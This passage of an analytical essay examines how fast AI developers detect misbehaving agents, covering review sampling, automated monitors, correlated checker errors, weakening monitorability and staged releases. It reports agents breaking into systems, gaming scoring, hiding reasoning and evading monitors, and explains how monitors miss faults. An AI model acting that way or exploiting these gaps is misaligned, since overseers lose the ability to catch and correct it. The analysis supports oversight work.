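| 77% | 77 of 100 | 207 of 900 | 27% |
| 60% | 60 of 100 | 360 of 900 | 14% |

The reviewer who is right 77% of the time flags most of the bad choices, but almost three-quarters of the flags are false alarms. A manager who investigated a few flags would have good reason to ignore the rest. The bad choices would then remain, even though the reviewer had correctly flagged most of them.

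Adding reviewers helps if they make different mistakes. If nine reviewers are each right 77% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 97% of the time. But this takes nine times as much expert work per decision, and the 97% figure doesn't hold if the reviewers share a blind spot. Agreement with experts is also only a proxy for being right, since a proposal that most of them dislike occasionally turns out to be the important one.

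If an agent chooses a mediocre project, the mistake may never become visible, because the project may still produce a respectable paper and nobody sees what the rejected one would have produced. People discover mistakes in programs more reliably over time. A computer can check all 13 million lines of the formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so a bad one-page proposal could easily go unnoticed for longer than an error in a proof of that length.

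A research funder could measure some of these hidden errors by paying for both projects in a random sample of pairs of proposals. After a year or two, judges who didn't know which proposal the AI system had preferred could compare the results. The funder would still learn about a bad choice only when the projects ended, and the value of some good research takes longer than that to become clear.

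## Whether automated checking keeps pace with longer tasks

In the invented example of an agent with a bad habit, people checked 100 of the 1,000 runs a day, and the expected wait before anyone caught the habit was 500 days. Suppose that a year later the company starts 10,000 runs a day and the same reviewers still check 100 of them. The expected wait is still 500 days, but the habit now occurs once a day instead of once every ten days, so about 500 runs contain it before the first catch, up from 50. The chance that someone catches a given error falls from 2% to 0.2%.

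The average number of affected runs up to the first catch is 1/(c·q), where c is the share of runs that people check and q is the catch rate. The share checked falls if output grows and reviewers' hours don't, and longer tasks can reduce it further. If each review takes ten times as long, the same people can check only 10 runs a day, and the expected wait grows to 5,000 days, almost 14 years. The wait grows less if longer runs give the misbehavior more chances to occur.

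Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that in spring 2026 the company was producing training environments faster than its systems could vet them. An environment is a set of tasks with a program that scores the model's work, and a faulty one can teach a model to cheat. Automated review flagged suspicious environments, but a person had to judge each flag. In April, Anthropic froze all changes for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments in use.

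### Checking every run

Automated checks can grow with output, unlike reviewers' hours. The table again uses 1,000 runs a day, with the habit appearing in one run in 10,000.

| Who checks | Runs checked a day | Catch rate | Expected wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 0.2 | 500 days |
| A monitor as good as the people | 1,000 | 0.2 | 50 days |
| A better monitor | 1,000 | 0.5 | 20 days |
| A monitor that shares the agent's blind spot | 1,000 | 0 | Never |

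Even a weak monitor can discover misbehavior sooner than people who check one run in ten, provided it reads every run. It needs to catch only 2% of cases to match the 500 days those people take.

*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes OpenAI's automated monitor, which reads each internal coding agent session after it ends, including the agent's reasoning, and sends suspicious cases to people. According to Blockchain News, the monitor covers more than 99.9% of traffic and finishes within 30 minutes of the end of a session.

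Falling prices make such coverage easier to afford. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. Task lengths grow about tenfold a year at the latest reported rate. If a monitor has ten times as much to read per run and pays a thirteenth of the price, checking one run costs 23% less than it did a year earlier. The total bill still rises if the company starts many more runs.

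This calculation assumes that a year-old monitor can still check current work. A company that needs its newest model to check that model's own work doesn't get the 13-fold saving. It can still set aside a fixed share of its computing for checks, so that checking grows with the agents' output. The Next Web reports that OpenAI has accepted a 20% computing overhead for new safety monitoring.

People remain the bottleneck if they have to review the alerts. If the better monitor in the table also raises a false alarm on 1% of ordinary runs, it produces about ten false alarms a day and one correct alert every 20 days, so about one alert in 200 is correct. One person could review ten alerts a day, but at 100,000 runs a day there would be a thousand. Reviewers who expect false alarms may also dismiss correct alerts, as Anthropic found when people wrongly cleared some flawed training environments.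 The overall catch rate is therefore the monitor's catch rate multiplied by the reviewer's.

### Errors that checkers share

Two checkers that each miss half of all errors would together miss a quarter if their mistakes were independent, but still half if they always missed the same errors. In the hospital example, the agent may have dropped patients because it treated patient numbers as ordinary numbers, in which leading zeros don't matter. An AI checker trained on much the same code could make the same assumption and approve the join.

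Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, two models that both answered wrongly gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a four-option question, two models choosing wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve, and that AI judges give higher scores to models that resemble them.

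Finding a fault in someone else's work is a different task from answering a test question, so these figures don't measure the share of agents' errors that an AI checker would miss. A checker can also run a test that the agent skipped. But the trend is a reason to doubt that a better model from another company will be an independent reviewer.

An AI checker can also adopt a mistaken belief from the agent it is checking. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the transcript of the Mythos 5 break-in, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because it accepted the model's stated belief that the systems were simulated. It flagged about 50% when the researchers removed the model's reasoning and left only the actions and their results. But removing the reasoning isn't a general solution. The same monitor caught another break-in, probably only because that model had written about the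 harm it had caused. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning would take more compute but might catch both break-ins.

Anthropic's results for a classifier that normally blocks dangerous actions in its coding product also varied widely between incidents. The classifier would have blocked more than half of the actions in two of the break-ins and 7% in the third, so its average catch rate would have been a poor guide to whether it would stop a particular incident.

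Testing a monitor on known incidents can fail to reveal the faults that both people and the monitor miss. According to AiNews, OpenAI's monitor for coding agents identified every incident that staff had reported. This is good evidence that it catches faults people notice, but weaker evidence that it catches the rest. Suppose a monitor catches all of 40 obvious faults but only six of 60 subtle ones. If staff report ten faults, all obvious, the monitor will have caught every reported fault but only 46% of all faults.

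A shared blind spot does more harm if a company cuts back on human review because its monitor performs well. If people checking 100 runs a day would take 500 days on average to catch a habit that the monitor never detects, people checking only ten would take 5,000. The monitor would still shorten the delay for faults it can recognize.

### Less for a monitor to read

Monitors also depend on agents leaving evidence. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* (May 2026) used 25 expert interviews to examine how oversight could weaken as models improve. By December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make agents easy to monitor were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

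One of these properties is that models write out their reasoning when a problem is hard. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without writing any working. The hardest problems any earlier model had solved this way would take about six minutes. An agent that can solve harder problems without writing out its reasoning leaves less text for a monitor to check. Recent models are also better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when researchers tell them to, and in simulated tests they more often evaded a monitor that saw only their actions.

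Two of AISI's results are more encouraging for long tasks. Models struggled to keep specified content out of their reasoning even when that reasoning ran to tens of thousands of words, and the monitor caught nearly all the cases requiring the most complex actions. The researchers had instructed the models to behave this way, so the tests don't show how often models do so in ordinary use. AISI still considers monitors a core part of oversight.

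Rein (2026), in *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, notes that the incidents of 2026 left a lot of evidence in logs and reasoning because models are still fairly bad at concealing what they do. Rein worries that a more capable agent could tamper with the records themselves, and a better monitor wouldn't help if the logs were unreliable. Rein therefore argues that developers should protect the software that stores and displays logs as carefully as any other critical system.

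### Faults that AI finds in software

In computer security, AI has clearly helped people find flaws faster. *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, November 2026) reports that more than 100,000 flaws had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck credits AI for most of the increase. VulnCheck itself had counted 93,450 published flaws by November 9. On CyberGym, a test of how well AI finds known flaws, models went from finding under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

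This faster discovery could make the recorded delays look longer. If people find 100 flaws in a year, with an average age of two years, and AI finds another 100 that are ten years old, the average age rises to six years, even though twice as many flaws have been found. To see whether discovery is getting faster, researchers would have to group code by the month it was written and compare how many flaws in each group were found within a year.

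Companies can also use AI to write proofs for formal verification, in which a proof checker confirms that a program meets a written requirement on every input the requirement covers. This used to be slow, and verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic and a partner, Theorem, announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it found (*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*).

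A proof checker doesn't share a language model's blind spots, but as in mathematics, it verifies only the formal statement. For one library, Claude proved that single-threaded test programs built from it can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Larger inputs could still cause such a crash, and the programs could still compute the wrong answer. Trying to prove that every patient in the input also appears in the output would have exposed the hospital's faulty join. Somebody would have had to think of that requirement, although it is much shorter than the program.

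### Finding is faster than fixing

Discovering a fault doesn't remove it. Since April 2026, Anthropic has used its models to look for security flaws in widely used software, in an effort called Project Glasswing. It reports many of the flaws to maintainers, the people who look after a program and are often volunteers, and keeps a public ledger. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports an analysis of the ledger by VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity, who counted 217 flaws marked as fixed by November 2 and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers.

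The number of fixes is probably higher. On its public dashboard, Anthropic (2026) gives counts for each step.

| Step | Findings by November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude produced a candidate flaw | 37,966 |
| An outside security firm reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firm confirmed it as real | 6,009 |
| Anthropic reported a flaw to maintainers, with or without outside review | 5,087 |
| Maintainers replied | 3,635 |
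| Maintainers released a fix | 629 |

The 629 fixes include the 217 marked as fixed in the ledger, according to KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), an article on a German AI site. By the larger count, maintainers have fixed about 12% of the reported flaws. The numbers drop most at an earlier stage, because outside firms have reviewed only a sixth of the candidates. Anthropic calls human review the "rate limiting step".

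In late May, Anthropic had counted 1,596 reports and 97 fixes. Over the next 164 days, it added about 21 reports a day, while maintainers released about three fixes a day. At that rate, maintainers would need almost four years to fix everything already reported. Some of this backlog is recent, since the number of findings listed in the ledger more than doubled between September 8 and November 2, and patches take time.

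VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that the ledger gained only 15 fixes in that period, while duplicates rose from two to 1,670. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate in the ledger as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own, so the increase shows how much sorting the findings need. Garrity takes the duplicates as a sign that other people found the flaws while they sat in the queue, but this definition doesn't support that reading. VulnCheck also sells data on security flaws, as KIberblick notes, which gives it a reason to be critical.

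Garrity's point about the burden on maintainers is better supported. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, partly because some maintainers had asked for everything. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, published 34 reports from Anthropic. He decided that 19 were not security flaws, confirmed six as minor flaws and had yet to decide on nine. Outside firms had confirmed 94% of the findings they reviewed, but that rate doesn't apply to findings nobody reviewed, and curl is only one project.

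Companies with paid security staff have kept up better. In an early update on Glasswing, Anthropic reported that a release from the security company Palo Alto Networks included more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before.

AI can also write patches, but not yet reliably for hard cases. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had ChatGPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8 patch six serious and complex flaws. The models rarely closed every known way to exploit a flaw without changing how the program behaved. Some patches passed the tests but didn't fix the underlying cause. Such a patch can lead to a new delay in discovering the flaw, because people believe it is gone.

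Developers can also know about a fault in a model and not correct it. Before the Mythos 5 break-in, Anthropic had seen milder forms of biased reasoning and had early versions of training environments designed to teach models to respect boundaries. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these environments and one without. It released the one without them because staff found it more usable and its alignment scores were only slightly worse. Anthropic now considers this a mistake. Earlier discovery would not have helped much here, because the existing evidence hadn't persuaded anyone that the problem was serious enough to change the decision.

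### Live monitors, later scans and staged releases

Developers have three main ways to shorten the delay in discovering misbehavior. They can monitor agents during a task, search stored transcripts afterwards, or release a model to a small group first. Each method shortens different stages of the delay.

| Method | Stages it shortens most | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Live monitoring | Waiting for a sign, and for someone to look | Computing, false alarms, interrupted work |
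| Later scans | Waiting for someone to look, and tracing related cases | Stored transcripts, computing, human review; harm has already happened |
| Staged release | Recognizing the problem and tracing it to the model | Slower release, and too few runs to reveal rare faults |

A live monitor can alert people to misbehavior that they would otherwise have no sign of. Rein cites a case in which an OpenAI agent contacted an outside chatbot. The company's monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run didn't end for another two and a half hours. The reviewer may have needed some of that time to recognize the problem, but the case shows that an alert can reach a person quickly without stopping the agent. The classifier that Anthropic built in August avoids this wait by blocking a suspicious action before it happens, ending the task and alerting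 a person.

Catching misbehavior quickly can slow the work being monitored. OpenAI made the first monitor for its long-running model deliberately cautious and has since had to reduce unnecessary interruptions. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests after its incident while it added live monitoring and tighter controls. It could not resume most of its testing until around the start of October, about two months later.

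Developers can limit the cost by checking in layers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists a sequence of probes, which check a model's internal activity for warning signs, then an AI reviewer, then AI investigators, and finally people. Anthropic's widest scan also worked in layers, so Claude had to read only 2% of the transcripts. But later layers can't recover what an early one discards. If the first layer catches 90% of cases and the second catches 80% of those, together they catch 72%.

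Live monitors also miss what agents do outside the monitored systems. The Next Web describes a two-month campaign of edits on a public website, apparently by AI agents, that OpenAI's monitoring did not reveal.

A later scan can use knowledge that nobody had when the agent acted. Anthropic gained such knowledge from OpenAI's disclosure, and its search then took only a day, though it missed one break-in. A company that has kept its transcripts can rerun a scan whenever it learns of a new kind of fault or gets a better model. But a later scan doesn't shorten the months-long wait before someone decides to search. Scanning every night would remove most of that wait, though only for faults the scanner already recognizes.

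In a staged release, knowledgeable people use the model for real work and can tell the developer directly when something seems wrong. This helps find problems nobody thought to test for, as happened with OpenAI's long-running model, but it works poorly for rare faults. If a small group starts 100 runs a day for 30 days, a behavior that occurs in one run in 100 should appear about 30 times. One that occurs in one run in 10,000 has only about a 26% chance of appearing at all, so the group would probably miss it even if it read every run perfectly.

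Catching a fault early can make it much easier to fix. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that a model in training was learning to exploit its scoring system. It went back to a version from before the behavior appeared and lost three days of training. If Anthropic had learned of the problem after release, it would have had to correct a model that customers were already using.

### When capability shortens the delay

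If a monitor reads every run, more runs per day shorten the wait to catch a recurring behavior. Suppose the behavior occurs in one run in 10,000 and the monitor catches 20% of cases. The expected wait is 50 days at 1,000 runs a day and five days at 10,000. If the agents' work has become so hard to judge that the monitor catches only 2% of cases, the wait at 10,000 runs a day is 50 days again. The wait therefore shortens as long as the catch rate falls by a smaller factor than the number of runs rises.

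When a monitor reads every run, the number of runs a fault affects before it is caught depends only on the catch rate. On average, it is five at a catch rate of 0.2 and 50 at 0.02. If a developer's catch rate fell by that much while its volume of runs rose tenfold, its discovery delay would stay the same, but each fault would affect ten times as many runs. Higher volume still doesn't make an error that occurs only once more likely to be caught.

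Greater capability is most likely to raise the catch rate in work with a clear test, such as finding a memory error that a researcher can reproduce or proving a stated property of a program. It is more likely to lower the rate when the agent writes down less of its reasoning, or when the checker has learned the same misconceptions as the agent.

People also have to be able to act on what the checks find. If a monitor detects a recurring misbehavior in five days but the developer needs four months to retrain the model, users will encounter the misbehavior for most of that time unless the developer withdraws the model or blocks the behavior.
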